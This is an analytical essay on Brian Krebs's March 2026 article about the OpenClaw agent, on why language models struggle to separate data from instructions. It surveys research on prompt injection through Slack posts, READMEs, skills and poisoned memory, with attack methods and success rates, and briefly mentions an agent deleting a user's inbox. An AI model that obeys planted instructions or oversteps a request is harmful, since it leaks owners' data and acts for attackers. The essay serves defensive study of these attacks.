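# KrebsOnSecurity on OpenClaw and the line between data and code

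## What the article said, and the software it described

On March 8, 2026, Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime and security, published "How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts" on his site, Krebs on Security. He argued that AI assistants with access to a person's files, accounts and programs are changing what organizations must defend against, and that they blur several lines that computer security has relied on. One is the line between data, the material a computer works on, and code, the instructions it carries out. His main example was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant then about three and a half months old.

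A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict how a given passage continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text, often words or parts of words. (OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation page uses a rough figure of four characters per token.) The context is all the text the model is given at one moment: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the software around it has fetched. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training.

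A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, a developer wraps it in software that scans its output for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format for the software to do something, such as run a command or send an email. Suppose a user asks for a dentist's appointment to be moved. The model requests the calendar, and the software fetches it and adds it to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and requests an email to the dentist, which the software sends. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a tool call. A program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out is called an agent.

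### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an agent for personal use. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, described it in the OpenClaw naming announcement of January 2026 as a platform that runs on the user's own machine and works from the chat apps the user already has. The machine can be a laptop, a home server or a rented one. The language model usually runs elsewhere, on the servers of a company the user chooses, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenClaw sends the model the context each time it needs a decision. The program, its files and its passwords are on the user's machine, but the text the agent is working on normally leaves it every time the model runs.

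The part of OpenClaw that stays running is called the Gateway. According to the project's README (its front-page description) from around early March 2026, the Gateway connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal, Microsoft Teams and other apps, and passes incoming messages to the agent. On most of these apps, if a stranger writes, OpenClaw by default replies with a short pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. This check limits who can give the agent orders by chat, but it doesn't limit what the agent then reads while doing a job.

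The agent's permissions determine what it can do, and the defaults are broad. In the owner's main session, tools run directly on the host machine with full access. An owner who lets the agent into group chats can run those sessions in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a program can reach, but has to turn that on. *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access*, by the security company Snyk, lists the access users typically grant, a level the project's own documentation called "spicy": the ability to run commands, read and change files, and send messages in their name.

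OpenClaw also doesn't require human approval for individual steps once its owner has set goals and permissions. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by Trend Micro, also a security company, compares it with OpenAI's equivalent, ChatGPT Agent, which asks for confirmation before it sends an email and blocks bank transfers altogether. Trend Micro still found the two products similar in most respects. It concluded that OpenClaw brings no new category of risk but makes the existing ones larger, because users can grant it any permission and nothing checks their choices. If that's right, what is true about data and code in OpenClaw should be true of agents generally.

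Krebs wrote that OpenClaw acts without anyone prompting it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a documentation page from January, describes a timer that prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default. According to the current OpenClaw page on the same feature, the software sends the model a fixed message telling it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a set phrase that the software discards. One item on the sample checklist is to look for anything urgent in the owner's inboxes. An agent set up this way goes through new mail around the clock, mostly with nobody watching, and anyone who knows the owner's email address can send it text to read.

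Memory works through files too. A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw writes notes to disk and loads them back into the context later. In early February, OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) page described a daily log and an optional file of longer-lasting facts, both in plain text that the owner could open and edit. The agent read that day's and the previous day's log entries when a session started. One drawback is that a sentence the agent copies into a memory file on Monday can be back in its context on Thursday without the email or web page it came from. The developers evidently came to see this as a problem. In the version that OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes, from the second half of 2026, the software records where memory came from and does not automatically load files marked as untrusted.

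OpenClaw can be given new abilities through skills, which are add-on folders containing written instructions for the model and sometimes program files. When a session begins, OpenClaw adds a list of the available skills to the context, with a name, short description and location for each, and the model can then open the one it needs. Users share skills through a public registry, ClawHub. With ClawHub switched on, the agent can also search for skills and install them itself. The OpenClaw documentation sensibly advises users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. The core of a skill is a page of English prose, yet it needs the same precautions as a program, which makes it a fair small example of what Krebs was writing about.

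OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, went through the history of its README and found the names Warelay, CLAWDIS, CLAWDBOT, Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw, in that order. Clawdbot was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that Steinberger dropped the name on January 27, 2026 at Anthropic's request. Moltbot lasted three days. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project.

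OpenClaw grew extremely fast by the measure everyone quoted, the number of users who had starred it on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the creation of the repository on November 24, 2025 and counted 117,532 stars on January 30. Griffiths, in *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, found 247,191 on March 2. That put it ahead of React, a very widely used toolkit for building websites, which had taken some 13 years to collect 243,438. Griffiths cautions that a star takes one click and records attention, not use. More limited evidence suggests that many people did run the program. Trend Micro cites a report that one organization in five had OpenClaw running without its IT department's approval, and iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* mentions a scan that found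 tens of thousands of installations reachable from the internet.

### The argument of the article

Krebs opened by claiming that assistants are shifting security priorities while "blurring the lines" between data and code, trusted co-worker and insider threat, and "ninja hacker and novice code jockey". The pairs have less in common than the list suggests. The line between data and code depends on how a machine treats what it reads. An assistant becomes an insider threat if it has an employee's access and misuses it, even by mistake. When a novice gets a chatbot to plan a break-in, the chatbot may be doing exactly what the novice asked.

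Krebs then introduced OpenClaw, which he described as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. He wrote that its initiative separates it from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which can do many of the same things. He quoted Snyk on the enthusiasm of early users, including developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. He contrasted this with two warnings. One came from Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox. The other came from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and founder of the security firm DVULN, who had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. O'Reilly had also shown how easily a hostile skill could spread through ClawHub, presumably with "What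 would Elon do?", the fake malicious skill that Infosecurity Magazine describes in its introduction to an interview with him.

Under the heading "When AI installs AI", Krebs called isolation, meaning control over who and what can communicate with an agent, a core tenet of securing one. He said it was needed because of prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it was given to process as an instruction to follow. His example, taken from the security firm grith.ai, was an attack on the coding assistant Cline that led to OpenClaw being installed on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it.

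In the January announcement, about five weeks before the article, OpenClaw's maker, Steinberger, had called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and told users to pick strong models. The README recommended Claude Opus 4.6, partly for its better resistance to such attacks. This advice leaves much of the defence to the model, and Krebs's claim about data and code depends largely on whether a model can provide that defence.

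A section on "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI) is mostly about Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. More than 1.5 million agents registered within a week of its launch, and its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a line of its code. The episode illustrates how readily people were handing work to agents, but it adds little to the argument about data and code.

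The next section, "Attackers level up," begins with CJ Moses of Amazon Web Services, who described an apparently low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker using commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries. Krebs uses this as evidence that the line between expert and novice is blurring. But Moses noted that the attacker moved on to easier targets when they met better-defended systems, so the AI had supplied speed and scale more than skill. The section then turns to a different risk, described by Roi Nisimi and Saurav Hiremath of Orca Security. They warned that an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network could go further by planting instructions in overlooked data fields that the company's agents later fetch. The agents would then do the intruder's work with access the company had granted them, so text in a data field would turn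 the co-worker into the insider threat.

Krebs next made the article's best-known remark, that the "gradual dissolution" of the traditional boundaries between data and code is among the more troubling aspects of the AI era. He attributed this to James Wilson, enterprise technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, but he was paraphrasing. The idea may well be Wilson's, but the wording can't safely be credited to him. Wilson's direct quotes are more practical. He says that he would not run these agents without first isolating them, and that he thinks many people simply install them on a laptop.

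The claim is also milder than it can sound in retelling. "Blurring" and "gradual dissolution" both describe a partial change that is still under way. Neither Krebs nor anyone he quoted said that AI assistants had erased the line, and none of them explained how the blurring happens. Krebs compared prompt injection to "machines social engineering other machines", using the security trade's term for manipulating people into giving up access. The comparison conveys what an attack looks like from outside but not why a model would obey a sentence it came across in a bug report. That is reasonable for a news article, but the missing explanation matters a good deal for deciding what to do, because a gullible employee can be trained and it isn't obvious that this problem can be fixed the same way.

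Krebs offered a rule of thumb rather than a mechanism. It came from Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, who had warned in June 2025 about the "lethal trifecta" of an agent having private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Krebs also expected the volume of code that AI now produces to overwhelm manual security review. Anthropic had just released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a human to review, and investors responded by cutting roughly $15 billion from the value of major cybersecurity companies in one day. Laura Ellis of the security firm Rapid7 thought it was premature to say that AI was replacing such companies.

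Krebs ends with a quotation from O'Reilly, who wrote that AI agents are useful and are not going away, and that their economics make wide adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". For O'Reilly, the open question is whether defenders can adapt fast enough to survive it. Krebs introduced him only as a penetration tester and founder of DVULN. By then OpenClaw had also taken him on as lead adviser to its security program, an appointment iTnews had reported by February 10. That gave him a stake in the project's future, which readers might have wanted to know. But the quotation probably comes from an article O'Reilly published in January, because the passage mentions "robot butlers" and SecurityWeek describes that article as built around a comparison of OpenClaw to a butler. If so, he probably thought adoption was inevitable while he was still only one of the project's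 critics.

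## The line between data and code, and whether a language model has one

Whether text is data or code depends on what the machine does with it. The word "delete" is data to a word processor that displays it, but code to a program that reads it as a command to remove a file. CERT.at (2025), an Austrian computer emergency response team, illustrates this with a story about an actor who slipped a wedding vow into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set, and afterwards nobody could find it in the official script. Nobody could tell from the words alone whether he had made a real promise, because they are the same in a play and in a wedding.

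The line between data and code is therefore a rule about how a system treats its input, and something has to apply that rule. KrebsOnSecurity didn't discuss what applies it. Databases and telephone exchanges both failed to enforce the line at one time, and engineers found a proper fix in both cases.

### How databases and telephones got the line back

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose a shop's website has a form for looking up a customer by surname, and the site builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL:

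`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and stops. If someone types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark, reads the name as O, and tries to interpret the remaining letters as SQL. The result is only an error message. But a visitor who knows SQL can type something valid after the apostrophe, such as a further condition that is true of every customer, and the page will then list the whole table. Changing a query through an input field in this way is called SQL injection.

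The cure is the parameterised query. The site first sends the database a query with a placeholder where the name belongs:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The database works out from this line alone that the query makes one comparison in one table. It receives the name separately and uses it only for that comparison. A search for O'Brien now finds O'Brien, and the hostile entry only makes the database look for a customer whose name is that entire text. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising one.

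The telephone network once had the same problem because it sent its control signals down the same line as speech. In the 1960s, a caller could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone that the network used as a control signal. A toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier retells the story in an essay about language models, Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but anyone who could speak into a phone could still imitate a control signal. Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, fixed the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, where callers' sounds could not reach them.

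Schneier doubted that the phone company's solution would work for language models, because people want data to affect what a model does, and much of its usefulness depends on this. He wrote, rather loosely, that models "self-modify" in response to their input. Reading an email changes the text a model produces, but not its parameters (the numbers fixed by training). His point still holds, because an agent's software acts on that text.

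### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking that agents lack the protection that databases have goes like this:

1. Engineers can cure injection when the executing machine can mark which part of its input is instruction.
2. A language model receives instructions and content as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced mark between them.
3. The software around the model carries out an agent's output with its user's permissions.

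If all this is right, anyone whose text the agent reads can try to direct it, and anyone who succeeds can act through it with the user's access. How often such attempts succeed varies a great deal from one model to another.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises the country on computer security, supports the claim about tokens. Its technical director for platforms research, David C (the NCSC doesn't print his surname), made the argument on December 8, 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. The system puts its own instruction and the candidate's CV into one prompt, so a candidate who hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it may get approved. In SQL, he argues, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something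 it stores or uses in a query. A language model doesn't separate the two this way, because it predicts a likely next token from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden sentence.

From this he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He is mostly warning developers who know web security and expect an equivalent of the parameterised query to be found. He also worries that companies now putting language models into most of their applications could repeat the experience of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of them had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

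### Ordinary computers mix programs and data too

Nearly all general-purpose computers since the late 1940s have stored programs and data in the same memory, as numbers, and a basic processor will run whatever numbers it finds at the address it goes to next. Attackers have long exploited this with buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory and the processor ends up running part of it.

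This does show that the line was never a natural one. It doesn't do much damage to the idea that a mark cures injection, because the remedy was once again a mark. Modern processors let the operating system label a stretch of memory as non-executable, and then refuse to run anything stored there. David C cites a different feature of Arm chips, the Memory Tagging Extension, which he describes as tagging memory by its purpose. (Strictly speaking, it catches a program that uses an address outside the block of memory meant for it, which stops many overflows at an earlier step.)

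Later attacks complicate the premise. Once attackers could no longer get their own bytes executed, they learned to feed a program data that made it run pieces of its own legitimate code in a harmful order. The hostile input remains data throughout, yet it determines what the machine does. Marking input as data prevents it from becoming instructions but not from steering the instructions already there, and an agent offers far more room for that than a processor does.

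Documents have also long blurred the line between data and code. One reader commenting on Schneier's essay remembered when it was a joke to tell newcomers that reading an email could give their computer a virus. Then Microsoft made it possible, the reader wrote, and went on to put scripting into word processors and spreadsheets. A person opens a spreadsheet with a macro, a small program saved inside the file, as a document, but the computer can run part of it as code. The line was therefore not intact when AI came along, and it would be wrong to read "gradual dissolution" as a process that AI began. But a macro is written in a programming language and has its own place in the file, so software can find it and block it. Microsoft began blocking macros by default in 2022 in Office files from the internet. An email program can't do the same with a sentence that makes a request, because nothing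 in the format distinguishes it from the sentences around it.

### Training the separation, and building it in

The statement that a model has "no enforced mark" depends on the word "enforced", because marks do exist. The software that assembles the context puts special tokens around each part to label it as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message or the output of a tool. Model developers train their models to treat these parts differently.

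OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from the company, developers and users, that they can conflict, and that each one has an authority level. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic has a similar ranking, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that documents, search results and tool call results count as information, and that Claude need not obey any instructions they contain.

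Writing such a rule into the prompt does little. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models did much worse when instructions from different sources conflicted, and telling them the order of priority helped little. Cues of social authority in the text influenced them more than the intended ranking did. Training works better. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, on tasks where a lower-priority instruction contradicts a higher-priority one. This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Its score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer, and fell from 0.46 to 0.40 on user preference.

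A model trained like this might learn to respect the source of an instruction, or it might only learn how overruled instructions are usually worded. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) separates these possibilities by using paired training examples. It takes two competing instructions for processing a text, assigns one to the system prompt and the other to the user, and then swaps them to make a second example. Since both examples contain the same instructions, the model can't tell from the wording alone which to follow.

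*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives good reason to worry about wording. The researchers examined the internal activity of four models to find out what the models use as evidence of who is speaking. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each role label in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output, which is where an instruction hidden in a web page would appear. If labels determined how the model represented the speaker, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and the probability of tool output never exceeded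 20 percent.

They got a similar result with text written in the style of a model's private reasoning. In one conversation, that text registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct label, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when they labelled everything as coming from the user. The labels have some effect, but the style of a passage has more, and whoever writes the passage controls its style.

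Ye and colleagues tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. A model that mistakes the source of a text also does not always follow the instructions in it. It can refuse an attack because the attack resembles ones from its training, without identifying where the text came from. Ye and colleagues believe that most current resistance works this way, which would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against people who keep rewording their attacks.

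These results also show that a language model does distinguish internally between data and instructions, so David C's claim that it doesn't needs a slight correction. But the model learned the distinction in training, and an outsider can fool it into confusing the two. His other statement, that current models don't enforce a security boundary inside a prompt, is more reliable.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to mark data in a way that text can't imitate. A model starts by converting each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it comes from, and the model has to infer from context whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. In ASIDE, the software labels the data tokens in advance, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees, taking the numbers two at a time and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b,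 a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, so the later layers receive different numbers for the same token depending on its role. The rotation loses no information and adds no parameters, and nothing an outsider writes can undo it.

The team then trained several models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them. To measure separation, they planted an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the planted instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models using conventional markers. The model carried out instructions planted in the data almost twice as often when the team gave them the ordinary embeddings of an instruction, which is fairly direct evidence that the rotation improved the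 separation.

Attacks through the data succeeded less often on average, but on one benchmark the success rate fell only from 45 to 36 percent. The models were small, at 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange with the roles fixed beforehand. An agent that runs all day, rereading its own notes and passing the output of one tool to the next, would be much harder to protect.

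David C argues that research on separation tries to impose a concept of instruction and data on a technology that lacks one. He had in mind detecting attacks, training models to prioritize instructions, and highlighting the data in a prompt, and his objection fits those well. It fits ASIDE less well, since there the distinction is in the input from the first layer on. But ASIDE still doesn't enforce the distinction. A database has no way to run a parameter as code, whereas ASIDE's rotation is only one of the things a trained network takes into account. Training makes the network less likely to follow instructions in the marked text, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Schneier expected that a researcher would eventually find a way to separate the two paths, and ASIDE looks like a real step towards that, though probably an early one.

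Even complete separation of data and code would leave agents open to attack. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between data that an agent mistakes for a command and data that distorts its judgement. An agent choosing a hotel has to read the reviews, and false ones can lead it to book a bad hotel even if they contain no instructions. Pure data can steer a processor in a similar way. Marking the reviews as data wouldn't help, because the agent is already using them as its user wanted.

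### What the surrounding software can refuse

A model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, and that program can block it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw does this. When the model outputs a command to run, the software checks it against a list of permitted commands and looks up whether the owner has approved it before running it.

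The premise about permissions is therefore the easiest of the three to make false, because it describes how people set agents up, and they can set them up differently. No email can make an agent send money if its software has no means of doing so. But then the user can't have it send money either.

OpenClaw's own checks had many flaws. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against the project between January 31 and April 15, 2026, and 77 of them concerned the component that vets commands. This component identified a command by examining its text, and several unrelated ways of writing a command could make it misjudge the command. This is a familiar kind of failure, but here the fault was in ordinary software rather than a language model. Installed skills were also a problem because OpenClaw treats them as a trusted source of instructions. One malicious skill worked entirely through the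 model's context, so it never went through the command checks.

Better engineering can close holes like these. A harder problem is that the software receives only the requested action, not the reason for it. As Suwansathit and colleagues point out, it therefore can't distinguish a tool call that an attacker induced from one that the owner intended. A rule can block every email to an unknown address, but to block only the emails that a stranger suggested, it would need a record of where each part of the request came from.

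### When the user wants the text acted on

In all the examples so far, the agent ought to ignore any instruction it finds in the data. But users often want an agent to follow such instructions. Most software projects come with a README, a file that explains, among other things, how to install the program. Someone who tells an agent to install a project by following its README is asking it to follow a stranger's instructions. An agent that treated the file strictly as data could summarise the installation steps but never perform them.

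Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". They planted instructions in a collection of 500 real READMEs telling agents to leak private files, and the agents often complied. The agent's job is already to follow the README's steps, and a planted step can look much like honest advice about backing up or synchronising files. In a small user study, none of the 15 participants detected the planted instructions. None of the 18 automatic defences the researchers tried detected the attacks reliably without raising too many false alarms.

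The database example has no equivalent of this. The shop never needs a surname to work as a command, so it loses nothing by treating every surname as data. The equivalent rule can severely limit what an agent gets done. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the instructions an agent meets in other people's text are harmless and helpful, like a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Earlier tests of defences contained few such instructions, so a defence could do well by discarding every instruction it found. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, each with at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to read to finish the job. Two filters designed to catch injected instructions couldn't tell the helpful ones from the hostile ones, and the agents using them completed almost none of the tasks.

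*AlignSentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, allows for the same problem in its data. It pairs tool outputs that contain no instruction with outputs that contain a legitimate one, such as a suggestion to add print statements while debugging. Recognising that a sentence is an instruction isn't enough to identify an attack, and where the sentence appears also matters. Li and colleagues note that a line in a website's official interface deserves more trust than the same line in a customer review.

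Suppose the user's manager sends an email asking to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not directly follow instructions in an email that a user shares, but should take their presence into account when acting on what the user has asked for. The meeting could still move to Friday, but the permission has to come from the user. If the user has told the agent to keep the calendar in line with colleagues' requests, that instruction authorizes the move, and the email only supplies the day. If the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent should mention the request and leave the calendar alone.

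Suppose the email also asks for the team's salary file. The manager may well have a right to see it, but an instruction to handle calendar requests doesn't cover salary files. If the sender is someone else using the manager's name, even moving the meeting is a mistake. Ye and colleagues begin their paper with a similar contrast between a manager's request to transfer funds, which is routine, and a stranger's, which could be catastrophic.

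In these cases the agent can correctly classify every sentence as outside content and still not know what to do, because it also needs to know whose text may authorise what. Colleagues might be allowed to move meetings, for instance, while no email from anyone can release a file. Few users will write down such rules. They will type "sort out my inbox" and the model will have to guess the limits, so security depends on the model's judgement again. Under the default that David C passes on, a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. That works for the manager, who can normally move a meeting. With the README, it would block the installation, because a stranger has no right to run programs on the user's machine unless the user grants it, and a user who typed "install this" probably thinks they just did.

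## How text an agent reads becomes an action: prompt injection and the Cline attack

Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, which also exploits programs that combine trusted and untrusted text. In March 2024 he complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking, a different attack. The blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, under which prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's prompt with someone else's text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. For example, a user might jailbreak a chatbot by persuading it to explain something its maker trained it to refuse.

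Jailbreaking and prompt injection usually have different victims. A jailbreaker is the model's own user and gets something the model's maker didn't want to give, whereas a prompt injection often harms the user. KrebsOnSecurity conflated the two by describing prompt injection as tricking a system into "disregarding its own security safeguards", which fits jailbreaking better. When a stranger gets an agent to forward an email, the agent acts for the wrong person but may not have disregarded any safeguard, since forwarding email is part of its job.

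Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types to the agent, like a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. This is hard to tell from jailbreaking in practice, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, counts any user who overrides the standing instructions as a direct injector. The person typing to a personal agent such as OpenClaw is normally its owner, so direct injection mostly matters when other people can write to the agent, for instance in a group chat. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent, so they leave text in a web page, a shared document or an email and wait for the agent to read it. Krebs's claim about data and code is mainly about indirect injection.

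Ordinary malware is a harmful program that the computer runs, so it can work without confusing a model. In February 2026 attackers spread a lot of it through ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry of skills. Li, Shu and colleagues report that a first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that later counts reached 1,184. The main campaign used fake error messages to get people to paste in a command that installed a password stealer. This trick fooled people, so it would also have worked on a site with no AI. An attack can also combine malware with prompt injection. In the attack on Cline, an injected sentence led an agent to run a harmful program.

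### From a message to an action

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a hostile message through the software. A user asks OpenClaw to summarise recent Slack conversations and turn them into a to-do list. One conversation is in a public channel, where an attacker has posted a normal-looking message that contains a hidden instruction.

OpenClaw's check on strangers doesn't help here, because no stranger has sent the agent an order. The agent fetches the message itself because its owner asked for a summary. The software then puts the message into the context, along with the owner's request, the standing instructions and whatever the agent has in memory.

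The model now works out its next step from all of that text. A planted instruction can add to the user's task instead of replacing it, and an attacker has good reason to leave the task intact. In the example, the agent writes the to-do list properly and also forwards the summary to a channel the attacker chose. The surrounding software carries out the forwarding like any other tool call. Li, Shu and colleagues found no limit on consecutive tool calls in OpenClaw's default configuration, so one planted sentence can start a long series of actions.

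Many attacks fail along this route. The agent may never open the message, the model may not follow the instruction, or the agent may lack the tool it needs. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by interpreting a vague request more broadly than its owner meant. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) classifies this separately as "harmful misoperation", which is sensible because removing hostile text from the context would not prevent it.

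### Instructions that wait in memory

The attack can outlive the conversation if the agent saves the text. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw with attackers who controlled only outside content, such as an email, a chat post, a forum thread or a marketplace listing. In the first session, the agent came across this content while doing a legitimate job. The content offered what looked like a useful fact to remember, for example that a certain kind of message should also go to one more address, but asked for nothing immediately harmful. The researchers then gave the agent a harmless task in a new session that kept the saved files but not the conversation history.

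The attack achieved its goal in 372 of 480 trials across four models. In the email and chat scenarios, the agent could do what the user had asked while also copying in the attacker, so the user had little reason to look for a problem. In the other two scenarios, the agent used a source the attacker preferred and returned a wrong answer.

A smaller experiment by the same team measured how strongly a note in memory influences the agent. The team added a harmless note telling the agent to include a short review of risks in its documents. The agent did so in 14 of 30 tasks. It never did so when the user's request overrode the note, and did so in 4 of 30 tasks when another line in memory told it to limit unrequested additions. So the agent treats a note in memory as something like a standing order of moderate strength. The owner can counter it only by knowing about it or by having guarded against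 such notes in advance.

These notes can also last. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested this with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash by planting a rule, running rounds of harmless activity, and then making the request meant to trigger the rule. After the longest run on OpenClaw, the attack still worked 63 to 87 percent of the time in three sets of tests, while in a fourth its success rate fell from 37 to 10 percent. By the time a rule is triggered, the original message may be long gone, which makes the cause hard to trace, as *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) points out.

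In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a live OpenClaw connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to get it to do 12 harmful things, such as leaking financial data or issuing refunds. Averaged over four models, these requests succeeded 24.6 percent of the time with nothing planted and 74.4 percent with false entries in memory. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10 to 44 percent. The researchers planted the entries by sending the agent chat messages, as its owner would, so the experiment shows more about what a false memory can do than about how easily an outsider can create one. The trials by Ma and colleagues are better evidence on the second point.

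Wang and colleagues also tried telling the agent to be careful about changing its own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87 to 5 percent, but that of legitimate changes fell from 100 to about 6 percent. The agents had mostly stopped learning and were no better at telling a real preference from a planted one.

Ma and colleagues got a better tradeoff by letting the agent save everything but keeping claims from outside in a separate area. The parts of the agent that plan and act don't read this area, and a claim leaves it only after a check against material the attacker can't write to. Successful attacks fell to 6 of 480, and the agent still did the user's task in 458. The prototype enforces the separation only through each part's instructions and list of tools, without an operating-system barrier, so the results are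 better evidence for the design than for a finished defence. They suggest that much of the trouble with memory comes from losing track of where a claim came from. OpenClaw's developers began recording the origin of memories later in 2026, and seem to have reached a similar view.

### What skills add

Unlike a web page that the agent happens to read, a skill enters the context because the owner installed it to tell the agent how to work. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the system prompt lists every installed skill, including those the agent never uses. A stranger who writes a skill's description therefore writes part of the system prompt, which tells the agent what it is and what it can do.

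Malicious skills are hard to stop by separating data from instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so the agent has to decide which of them are bad. They planted instructions in 23 skills and tested 202 combinations of planted instruction and task on coding agents. The attacks had success rates of up to 80 percent. They also repeated the plainly harmful attacks five times with small variations, and with most models over half of those attacks worked at least once.

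One example from Schmotz and colleagues is a skill for making presentations. Along with advice on colours and layout, it tells the agent to back up each finished file to a central server. Doing so is part of the agent's job if the company has approved the server, but otherwise it gives the company's documents to a stranger. The instruction alone doesn't show whether the backup is authorised, so the researchers tested such cases with a written policy that either allowed or forbade the action. The README files in the previous section raised the same difficulty, but an agent usually follows a README once, while a skill can apply every time the owner makes a presentation.

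Some skills also contain program files, which can do harm the way ordinary malware does. Wang and colleagues note that such a script runs directly on the owner's machine without the model inspecting it. A model that is good at spotting hostile text may therefore still start a malicious program.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of misplaced trust long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In Hardy's account, the company had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something the machine can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output.

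The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change that file named it as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and it used its own for a request that should have depended on the user's. University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe a simpler version of the same attack, in which the compiler updates the billing file itself.

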